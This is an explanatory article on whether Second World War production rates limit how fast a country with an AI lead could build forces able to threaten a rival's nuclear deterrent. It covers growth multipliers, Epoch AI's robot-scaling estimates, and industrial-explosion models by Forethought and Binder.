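# Wartime arms production as a limit on how fast a military buildup can go

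## What a military buildup consists of and how its speed is measured

A military buildup is a sustained increase in the weapons, equipment and personnel of a state's armed forces. The fastest large buildups on record were in the Second World War, when industrial states converted car plants, shipyards and engine works to arms production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the wartime surge, and fighter aircraft output about 2.8-fold.

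Those growth rates are relevant to the newer question of how fast a country with a lead in artificial intelligence could arm. If AI greatly speeds up research and manufacturing, such a country might be able to arm much faster than its rivals. That speed matters most for forces that might threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent.

### Why a disarming capability would take large numbers

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. While two nuclear states both have it, neither can attack the other without expecting devastation in return. That protection would disappear if one state gained a disarming capability, meaning forces able to destroy or block nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can retaliate.

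Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to gain such a capability on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization. A state could destroy the whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough that retaliation is no longer a credible threat. The first and third require large amounts of hardware. Sensors would have to watch very large areas, including tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Strike weapons would have to hit every target at nearly the same time, because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Interceptors would have to outnumber both incoming warheads and their accompanying decoys, which are often much cheaper to build.

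Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, discuss a claim by the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent systems could find a rival's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that this would work, partly because physics limits how much usable sound travels through seawater. Even if it would, someone would have to manufacture those billions of drones, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made roughly 16 million drones in 2025.

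The speed of a buildup matters because rivals can react. Winter-Levy points out that a country filling the ocean with sensors or building large missile defences would make physical changes that others could see, giving them time for countermeasures. A slow buildup might therefore never produce the ability to disarm a rival, however large it became.

### From decision to fielded force

A buildup starts when a government decides what it wants, finds the money and signs contracts. Engineers then design the weapon or adapt an existing design. Manufacturers order machine tools, build or convert factories, train workers, and then begin production and increase output. Finally, the armed forces take delivery of the weapons and form operational units with them. These stages can overlap. Some programmes start production and build bases before testing is finished, which is called concurrency.

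Lead time is the delay between the decision or contract and the first delivery. It is about two years for some current American missiles, such as the Patriot interceptor and the Tomahawk, according to *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain* (McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer, 2026). Producing in volume takes longer. In the First World War, American industry typically needed 12 to 18 months to go from an initial artillery order to quantity production, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020).

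Much of this delay depends on whether suitable factories already exist. *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on the subject, distinguishes speeding up production in existing plants from adding new lines and factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing civilian factory to a new product might take six to ten months in the United States.

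Fielding a force also takes time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a force must be equipped, trained and sustained before it reaches the capability its designers intended. Cancian and colleagues write that the United States was already mobilizing as fast as it could by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, yet its forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944. People usually arrived before weapons did, and *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) describes American recruits of that period training with sticks in place of guns. Automation may not reduce the number of people needed, since uncrewed aircraft have so far required as many as crewed ones, according to Harrison.

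### Capacity, production rate, stock and fielded force

Four quantities describe how far a buildup has got, and public discussion often runs them together.

- **Capacity** is the output that factories could sustain if they ran fully, with all their inputs.
- **Production rate** is the number of units they actually finish in a month or a year.
- **Stock** is the number of units in hand: everything built so far, less whatever the owner has fired, lost or given away.
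- **Fielded force** is the part of the stock that armed forces have received, can crew or run automatically, can keep supplied, and have tested as part of a working system.

American production of 155-mm howitzer shells since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how far output can fall short of a target. The Army wanted to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) summarizes the main findings of the Department of War Office of Inspector General's review, *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026).

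Here capacity grew, at least on paper, but the production rate did not rise with it. The Army invested $469 million in a plant in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 to forge the metal bodies of the shells. Its share of the goal was 30,000 a month, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. The contractor had adapted equipment meant for an older shell, and by the time of the review had not produced any bodies that met the specification. Meanwhile the Army was expanding the plants that fill and pack the shells, aiming for 140,000 a month by December 2027. One of them, in Kansas, accounts for 12,000 a month "at full operational capacity" (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*). But these plants can only fill the bodies they receive, and the three other forging plants were due to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 a month by September 2026, as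 Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

The production rate rose while the stock fell. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) put monthly output at 40,000 in June 2025, up from 14,500 at the time of the invasion. Over the same years the United States sent millions of shells to Ukraine, whose forces were at one point firing about 8,000 a day. That is about 240,000 a month, or about six times American output even after the increase.

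If the shipments stopped, the stock of shells in American depots would grow. But once every artillery unit had a full supply, more shells would not add to the fielded force until the Army also had more howitzers, crews and trucks.

A country can also have a large stock of weapons but a low production rate. Cancian and colleagues calculated that the United States would need an average of 8.4 years to replace its existing inventories of major weapons if its factories produced at their fastest possible rates.

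### The arithmetic of growth

The usual measure of speed is the annual multiplier, m: the production rate in one year divided by that of the year before. If output starts at r0 units a year and grows at a steady pace, then after t years the production rate is r0 × m^t. Two other quantities follow from this, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

Doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln m

Cumulative output = r0(m^t − 1) / ln m

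The first comes from asking when m^t equals 2. The second adds up production continuously from the start to time t. (If m is exactly 1, output is flat and the total is simply r0 × t.)

A hypothetical country that starts out making 1,000 sensors a year and triples its production rate annually has a doubling time of 7.6 months. After two years it is producing 9,000 a year and has built about 7,300 in all. After three years the rate is 27,000 a year and the total is about 23,700, so the country built roughly two-thirds of its sensors in the third year.

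If the country needs 20,000 sensors and m is 3, it will have them in about 34 months. It would take 47 months if m were 2, and 29 months if m were 4. If growth starts only after an 18-month delay, and we ignore the few sensors made in the meantime, the 34 months become 52. Shortening that delay by a year brings the date forward by a year. To gain the same year through faster growth alone, the country would have to raise m from 3 to more than 7.

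Preparation sometimes shortens delays of that size. The Winchester Repeating Arms Company judged that prewar planning cut a year from the time needed to expand M1 Garand rifle production, according to CSBA, an American defence think tank.

Denain and Rivière compiled annual multipliers for several cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. The doubling times below follow from their wartime figures.

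| Case | m before | m during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

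Multipliers tend to be high when production starts from a very small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but from a base of about 16,000 a year, and they regard the trend as probably anomalous. Multipliers also depend on the period and on whose factories are counted. American shell output alone rose from 14,000 to 36,000 a month in about four years, an average annual multiplier of roughly 1.3, while the Army's goal required about 1.7. Growth may not have been steady over those years. The March 2026 figure is lower than the June 2025 figure, so either growth had stopped by then or the two figures were counted differently. A constant multiplier is a simplification in any case, because real surges level off as factories reach capacity and also gain from the learning curve, the fall in labour or cost per unit as more units are built.

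### Mobilization and surge

How fast arms output can grow depends on how much of the economy a government is willing to disrupt. Under total mobilization, the state directs most of the economy toward war and holds down civilian output. Under partial mobilization, arms output rises a great deal while the civilian economy carries on. A surge is narrower than either, a rapid rise in the production rate of a weapon, with or without mobilization of the civilian economy.

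American official usage differs on all three terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define partial and total mobilization by the size of the forces. Partial mobilization can mean calling up as many as a million reservists for up to 24 months, and total mobilization means creating units beyond the existing force structure. *The Industrial Base at War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives an official definition of surge that covers only faster production from "existing facilities and equipment" without a declared national emergency. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, likewise treats surge as distinct from the wartime mobilization of commercial firms.

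A country's military share, the part of its total output that goes to the military, roughly indicates how far it has mobilized. Harrison puts the American share at 43 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the Second World War and 14 percent in the Korean War. McGrath and colleagues put it at about 3.5 percent today. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives 39.6 percent for Ukraine and 7.5 percent for Russia. Harrison suggests a practical maximum of 35 to 45 percent, depending on the country, the length of the war and the amount of foreign aid. However, the share measures spending, and a country can spend heavily on imported weapons or soldiers' pay without its factories making much more.

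### What "upper bound" means

An upper bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed under stated conditions, so anyone who claims that some rate is an upper bound on military buildups has to specify the quantity (such as the multiplier or the fielded force by a certain date) and the conditions, including the kind of mobilization and the technology available. Harrison writes that a country's readiness to mobilize "sets the upper bounds" on how fast its military can grow, but peacetime investment can raise those bounds.

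The fastest recorded growth rate is a lower bound on the fastest possible rate. Treating it as an upper bound requires a further argument that whatever limited production then would do so again. Denain and Rivière state explicitly that their historical cases suggest growth of that size is physically achievable but do not establish whether faster growth is possible. The recorded rate may also not be repeatable, because a particular state achieved it while making a particular product from a particular starting point.

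A limit can apply to growth, which caps m, or to delay, which sets a minimum wait before growth can begin, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Shortening the delay brings every target forward by the same number of months, while raising m saves more time the larger the target is. Relative to a limit on delay, a limit on growth therefore matters more for a buildup of several million drones than for one of a few thousand interceptors.

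The disagreement is about whether the fastest growth a modern state with advanced AI could achieve is close to the fastest of the Second World War, well above it, or below it.

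## The view that wartime production rates are close to the limit

Wartime production rates may be close to the limit because a modern government in a hurry could hardly expect better conditions than those of a total war. Governments in total wars spent almost without restraint and had the legal power to direct factories, workers and materials. They could take over civilian industries that already made complicated machines in large numbers, and they tolerated a great deal of waste.

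Arms output nevertheless took years to peak. Before the war, American workers built aircraft piece by piece, largely by hand, according to Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). The federal government eventually owned about 90 percent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity, and late in the war the armed forces were junking planes that needed only minor repairs. Yet aircraft output did not peak until 1944, four years after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year.

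An AI-driven buildup, like a wartime one, would require putting up buildings, installing and testing machinery, and buying motors, metals and electronics. AI could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the weapons. Even the very rapid growth described in Forethought's *The industrial explosion* begins with a phase in which people do the physical work under AI direction. If this is right, assembling a force large enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent would take years, giving rivals time to respond.

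The growth rates in this argument come from research on manufacturing, and the claim about rivals comes from writing on deterrence.

### What Epoch AI found

Denain and Rivière, in an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, ask how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and capital were essentially unlimited. Their historical evidence is the annual multipliers (m) before and after each wartime demand shock in the earlier table, plus a sixth case, American synthetic rubber. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The "speed-up" is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it, and the final column is the time needed to build a stock equal to 50 years of starting output.

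| Case | m before | m after | Speed-up | Years to build the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
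| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 9.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Fighters, both kinds of tank and artillery shells fall in that range. Synthetic rubber is far above it, but that industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. Drones are below it, even though producers started in artisan workshops, without conventional factories, and reached more than 2 million units a year.

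The speed-up compares growth rates, not levels of output, so the result depends on how fast a product's output was already growing. For mature products such as robotic arms and drones, Denain and Rivière get doubling times of 10 to 16 months, or annual multipliers of about 1.7 to 2.3. For four-legged robots, a newer product whose output already doubles every 10 months, they get 5 to 8 months. A five-month doubling time means an annual multiplier of about 5.3, higher than any wartime figure in the table, so their method does not treat the wartime multipliers as a maximum.

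They then compare the historical rates with what making robots requires. In their scenario, the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years of growth at the historically accelerated rates would raise annual production to between 10 and 30 million. After accounting for factories and parts, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

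Much of the difference comes from the wait for factories, which would take up most of the first year. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual in China. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a very large plant in Louisville from combustion-engine to electric vehicles. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gearing between a motor and a joint, and current world output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

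Drones face fewer of these obstacles because producers can expand without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 in the same scenario. They call 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion hard to reach. Aschenbrenner's billions of tiny drones would therefore take several years of world output even at the ambitious rate, unless drones that small were much easier to make than existing ones.

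All of these estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière do not model a superintelligent AI directing it. They also mostly set aside robots building more robots, which they expect to become crucial only after manufacturers have deployed large numbers of capable machines. They never call their rates a ceiling. They say it is unclear whether the historical cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots, since demand for machines that can replace much of human labour might exceed anything in the table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Treating their figures as a ceiling requires the further assumption that AI management and robot labour would make little difference.

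### How long a large stock would take

Suppose a country makes 1,000 underwater sensors a year and wants 50,000 of them. At its current production rate it would need 50 years. If output instead grows steadily by a factor of m each year, the formula for cumulative output gives the time T in years:

T = ln(1 + 50 ln m) / ln m

At the rate for artillery shells (a multiplier of 1.7), the country would have its sensors after about 6.2 years. It would take 3.8 years at the rate for American fighters (2.8) and 2.8 years at the rate for synthetic rubber (4.65).

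These times leave out any delay before growth begins. If the country first had to spend two years building factories, the times would rise to 8.2, 5.8 and 4.8 years. If it instead converted existing plants in eight months, they would be 6.9, 4.5 and 3.5 years. Adding the delay may overstate the total somewhat, because a multiplier averaged over several years of war can already reflect time that manufacturers spent waiting for new plants.

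In another respect, the figures are optimistic, because they are based on constant growth until the whole stock is complete. By then the production rate would be about 28 times its starting level in the slowest of the three cases and 78 times in the fastest. Expansion on that scale is possible, since the value of annual American aircraft output rose 70-fold between 1939 and 1944. But part of that growth came from taking over capacity in the car industry and elsewhere. Once a country has converted that capacity, further growth has to come from new factories.

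The calculation shows that it is hard to get the time below two years. Even if output grew tenfold every year, more than twice the fastest multiplier in the table, the 50,000 sensors would take about 2.1 years. To have them within one year, the country would have to increase its production rate about 280-fold during that year. A buildup could therefore still take years even if AI pushes growth well above wartime rates, as long as the force a country needs is very large compared with what it already makes. It would not take years if the country already had a large stock, or if a much smaller force were enough.

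### Whether rivals could use the time

Winter-Levy argues that rivals would have time to react to a visible buildup, partly because missile defences take years to develop, as he says in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If so, there would be dangerous periods.

He also describes an important exception, in which a state could use AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects. Its rivals might never notice, and the time it takes to build weapons would not protect them because this improvement doesn't require building any. States also don't always use the time they have. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt its submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. This gave the US Navy a temporary advantage in tracking them,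 but never enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, will take three years to build. It argues that even this optimistic schedule would give a rival more than enough time to add warheads or sabotage the project. But it concludes that deterrents mostly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can advance its own AI. On this view, China could probably keep renewing its deterrent, while Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, would eventually lose its position.

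In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaches a similar judgement for reasons that do not involve factories. ASI here means artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important areas. Delaney writes that disarming a rival before it notices would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence, because states can isolate their command systems from outside networks and a mostly successful attack could still leave dozens of warheads. He also expects AI progress to be slow enough for China to notice and react. Still, he gives a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

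None of these three sources relies on wartime production. Winter-Levy and the essay take their historical examples from the Cold War, and the three-year figure for Golden Dome is an official forecast for one programme. The wartime record could strengthen their case by giving a rough idea of how many years a buildup would take, but whether the rival would have enough time depends on what it needs to do.

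Some responses to a buildup are slow. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A buildup at the fighter-aircraft rate would take four to six years, so a rival on that schedule could not finish its response in time. Other responses are much faster. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building decoy mobile missile launchers, neither of which requires advanced technology. A rival that relies on cheap concealment is therefore in a better position than one that needs new submarines.

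A rival could also build more missiles, but Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that this would work for long. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. But Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering, testing and administration. In his example, a leading state with $100,000 interceptors could stop each new missile for a tenth of what its rival paid to build it.

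That objection is compatible with the claim that a buildup takes years. A cheaper interceptor still needs a production line, and Pimpale does not estimate how quickly a country could set one up. But time helps the defender only if its countermeasures cost less than the weapons they are meant to defeat. If Pimpale is right about costs, a slow buildup might also succeed, because the rival would fall further behind with each round of spending.

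### From the fastest so far to the fastest possible

The aircraft record only partly supports the assumption that the limits on wartime production would also apply to an AI-driven buildup. Physical shortages of factories, machine tools and materials slowed production, but according to Potter, so did incomplete drawings, constant design changes and inexperienced workers. AI might reduce these last three problems. Production also peaked when it did partly because the armed forces had more planes by 1944 than they could easily handle, so the industry might have been able to produce more.

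The sample is also small. If the six cases in the table were random draws from a larger pool of similar emergencies, a seventh would have a one-in-seven chance of being the fastest yet, even without any new technology.

Some people go further and treat the wartime record as a floor. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, an article on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests multiplying estimates based on human performance, such as the wartime expansion, by about five. He would use the result as a lower bound for a world in which superintelligence is involved at every stage of production. He presents the fivefold adjustment as a guess. The same wartime data can serve as a floor or a ceiling, depending on assumptions about AI.

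Small starting bases tend to push multipliers up. The same commenter roughly estimates from the data that American combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one to two years early on, then roughly doubled each year. A single average hides this slowdown, and the early growth rate is little help in predicting later growth.

Starting from a smaller base does not shorten the buildup. If the country that wants 50,000 sensors made only 100 a year instead of 1,000, it would need about 6.1 years at the fighter-aircraft rate. If its output rose tenfold in the first year and then grew at the fighter-aircraft rate, it would need about 4.8 years, still a year longer than if it had started with 1,000.

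The effect can also make a forecast look more cautious than it is. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, partly because factories take time to build. If production began at 1,000 a year, reaching a total of 100 million in ten years would require output to grow about 3.2-fold every year. That is faster than American fighter production grew, and for much longer. Reaching the same total in twenty years would require output to grow about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as for artillery shells.

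Growth multipliers depend heavily on the starting point, so limits on shared inputs support the argument better than limits on finished weapons. Production of a new weapon can start from almost nothing, but the weapon's parts often come from industries that are already large and cannot grow tenfold by opening a single factory. For example, Denain and Rivière expect output of precision reducers to rise about fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and think a demand shock could make the increase 10- to 30-fold.

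## The view that AI could exceed every wartime rate

Shortages of precision reducers and other shared inputs would matter less to an economy that could make all its own inputs, including its workers. Wartime governments could move people from shops to shipyards, but they could not produce more people. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, output could keep compounding as long as materials and energy lasted. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in their 2025 research note for Forethought, a research organization.

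### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can advise each of them as they work. AI also plans whole factories and large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the increase | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
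| Better-run organizations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers move to manual work once AI does their jobs |

The first two factors are based on measured differences, but multiplying them probably counts some of the gain twice, since top firms may be ahead partly because they employ better workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds a much smaller gain in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average one, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. The third factor is a guess, and doubling the number of manual workers would also require more tools and materials. A tenfold gain therefore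 looks high unless AI finds methods much better than any firms use today, which Davidson and Hadshar consider possible.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and automated factories make more robots and more factories. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

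Davidson and Hadshar reach their one-year figure in two ways. First, American manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. Second, they estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would have to build new factories and rushed construction is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the engineering that makes up part of a robot's cost. At the end of their appendix, they put the first doublings at "a few years", so the one-year figure is only a rough guide.

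Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, the number of robots would rise 512-fold in a little over five years. The same increase would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and seven years if it doubled after every fifth.

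The third stage, in which very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, is the most speculative. Small things are generally quicker to build, and living things show that fast copying is physically possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But flies and rats do not make anything an industrial economy needs. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder points out that some algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or form large, stable structures.

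There may be ways to reach such speeds without atomic-scale machines. Binder estimates that a solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25 could produce enough energy to copy itself within weeks. The whole economy could grow that fast only if vehicles, robots and chips could too, and Binder is less sure about those. An engineer commenting on the third part estimates that an automated machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks.

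### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

The evidence is best for the second stage, because governments already record what it takes to make most things. Input-output tables show what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

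The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American tables covering 398 industries to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy's physical capital could reproduce itself. With only one kind of machine, the calculation would be easy. If each machine made 0.8 new machines a year and a tenth of all machines wore out, the stock could grow at a rate of 0.7 a year. In a real economy, steelmakers need machinery and machine builders need steel, so every industry has to expand together. Binder's condition for this is

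x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what industries use up in making other goods, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at the rate g. Households get nothing. The largest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / g years and an annual multiplier of e^g.

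The answer depends on how hard factories run, and Binder considers four levels:

- **Current use** is how factories operate now.
- **Full capacity** means no idle machines during existing shifts.
- **Emergency use** means running around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with normal stops for maintenance and cooling.
- **Every hour of the week** is a theoretical maximum with no stops at all.

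Binder starts by treating labour as free and then adds what would slow growth. The economy would have to build the robots and computers, but they would be a small part of its output. A $30,000 robot that replaces $260,000 of labour a year pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at emergency use would rise from 11 months to 18.

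Mining also becomes more expensive as the best deposits run out. This matters little for metals, but building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil reserves. An economy running on solar power and batteries instead would take about 18 months to double at emergency levels of use, not counting construction delays.

Those delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because a half-built factory ties up capital that could have been multiplying elsewhere. Binder illustrates this with a simplified economy. If capital would grow at a rate a with no delay, and new capital takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). When a is 1 and the delay is six months, g is about 0.7. Making the machines four times as productive would raise a to 4 but g only to about 1.7. Better machines therefore help less and less unless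 construction also gets faster.

Finally, people consume some of what the economy makes, so the last row of the table below uses a standard economic model of how much a society would choose to save. Each row includes the corrections above it, and the doubling times follow from Binder's growth rates.

| Doubling time in months | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency use | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
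| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| With robot and computing costs | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| With construction delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| With consumption | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects automated factories to fall between the last two columns. If the economy reinvested everything, it would double in about 9 to 14 months.

### Why the first doubling takes years

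These figures are for an economy already rebuilt for growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of the American economy to about 17 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but few of the machine tools needed to make more machines.

Binder therefore modelled the transition industry by industry, with households continuing to consume at least as much as they do now. Energy output is a rough measure of the economy's size, since making anything requires energy. In Binder's summary of the results, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

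In the model, how quickly energy output doubles depends on saving and construction times. Doubling takes 2.4 years even if factories run around the clock, construction takes no time, and the economy reinvests as much as it can. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With less saving and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

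Taking existing buildings and equipment apart for reuse saves a few months at most. Much of this capital is producing things people need, and most of the rest is housing or other property of little use for making machinery. The model does not cover conversion like that of the Second World War, when car plants switched to making weapons.

Some industries would grow much faster than energy production. Output of machinery and basic metals would double within months, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. A country might therefore multiply its output of some weapons well before its energy output had doubled. But the model's timeline starts only once AI and robots can do all the work, so it excludes any time needed to reach that point.

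### Whether the model beats wartime rates

Output that doubles every 9 to 14 months multiplies by about 1.8 to 2.6 a year, which is less than the wartime multipliers for American fighters (2.8), tanks (4.5) and synthetic rubber (4.65). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the wartime figures are for single products, which can grow much faster than the economy as a whole. Total physical output currently takes decades to double. Still, the model's main results do not show that AI could produce a particular weapon faster than a wartime government did.

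Wartime output levelled off after a few years, but an automated economy could keep growing because its robot factories could continue to multiply. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months once it had been rebuilt for growth. If its energy output first doubled after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3, that output would be about 16 times its starting level after ten years. But it would not have doubled by the end of the fourth year, whereas American aircraft output rose 70-fold during the war.

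Changing production methods could raise the growth rate further. Binder's third part considers factories without offices, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Some of those methods date from 1947, when American industry needed much less capital for each unit of output. Cheap robots could make these older methods economical again by doing the extra work. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, or an annual multiplier of about 2.7 to 7.4. The upper end would exceed every wartime multiplier in the earlier tables, though Binder regards several of the gains as uncertain.

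A military buildup would also slow this growth, because weapons do not make more machines. Suppose a country whose economy can grow at the rate g wants as many weapons as possible by some deadline. Its best plan is to put all its output into expansion until 1/g years before the deadline, then all of it into weapons. If its economy can double every 14 months, it would switch about 20 months before the deadline.

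Using self-reproducing factories to build more factories first, and then switching to weapons, would yield only about 1 percent more weapons in two years than making weapons from the start. It would yield 65 percent more over four years and 3.6 times as many over six. These estimates are generous because they are based on an economy already rebuilt for growth and factories that can switch to weapons immediately. Even so, self-reproducing factories would do little for a buildup that had to finish within two years. In a longer buildup, rivals would see several years of factory construction before most of the weapons appeared.

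### The assumption of full automation

All of Binder's growth rates assume that AI and robots can do every job needed for production. Replying to comments on the first part, Binder says the model assumes that the necessary research is already done and that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. One commenter worries that chip production could not expand fast enough. Binder doubts this but has not investigated it in detail.

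Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but argues that economists who predict slow growth for that reason are making a claim about technology. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same caution applies to using the results to forecast how fast a country could arm.

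Partial automation could allow a large increase. Binder argues that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the remaining one. By the same arithmetic, automating 70 percent of the work would allow only about a 3.3-fold increase. Automating the last few tasks would therefore be very valuable, but they may also be the hardest to automate.

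The argument also requires that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. Former drivers and clerks might learn general assembly in weeks or months. But if the remaining tasks involved adjusting precision machine tools, the buildup would be limited by how many people already had the skill and how quickly they could train others. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, but a shortage of specialists could slow a buildup long before then.

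### Cheaper weapons without better robots

Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in hardware costs needs a much weaker assumption, because it does not depend on any progress in robotics.

Some of the evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and delivering what they sell, including technicians' pay, materials and some engineering.

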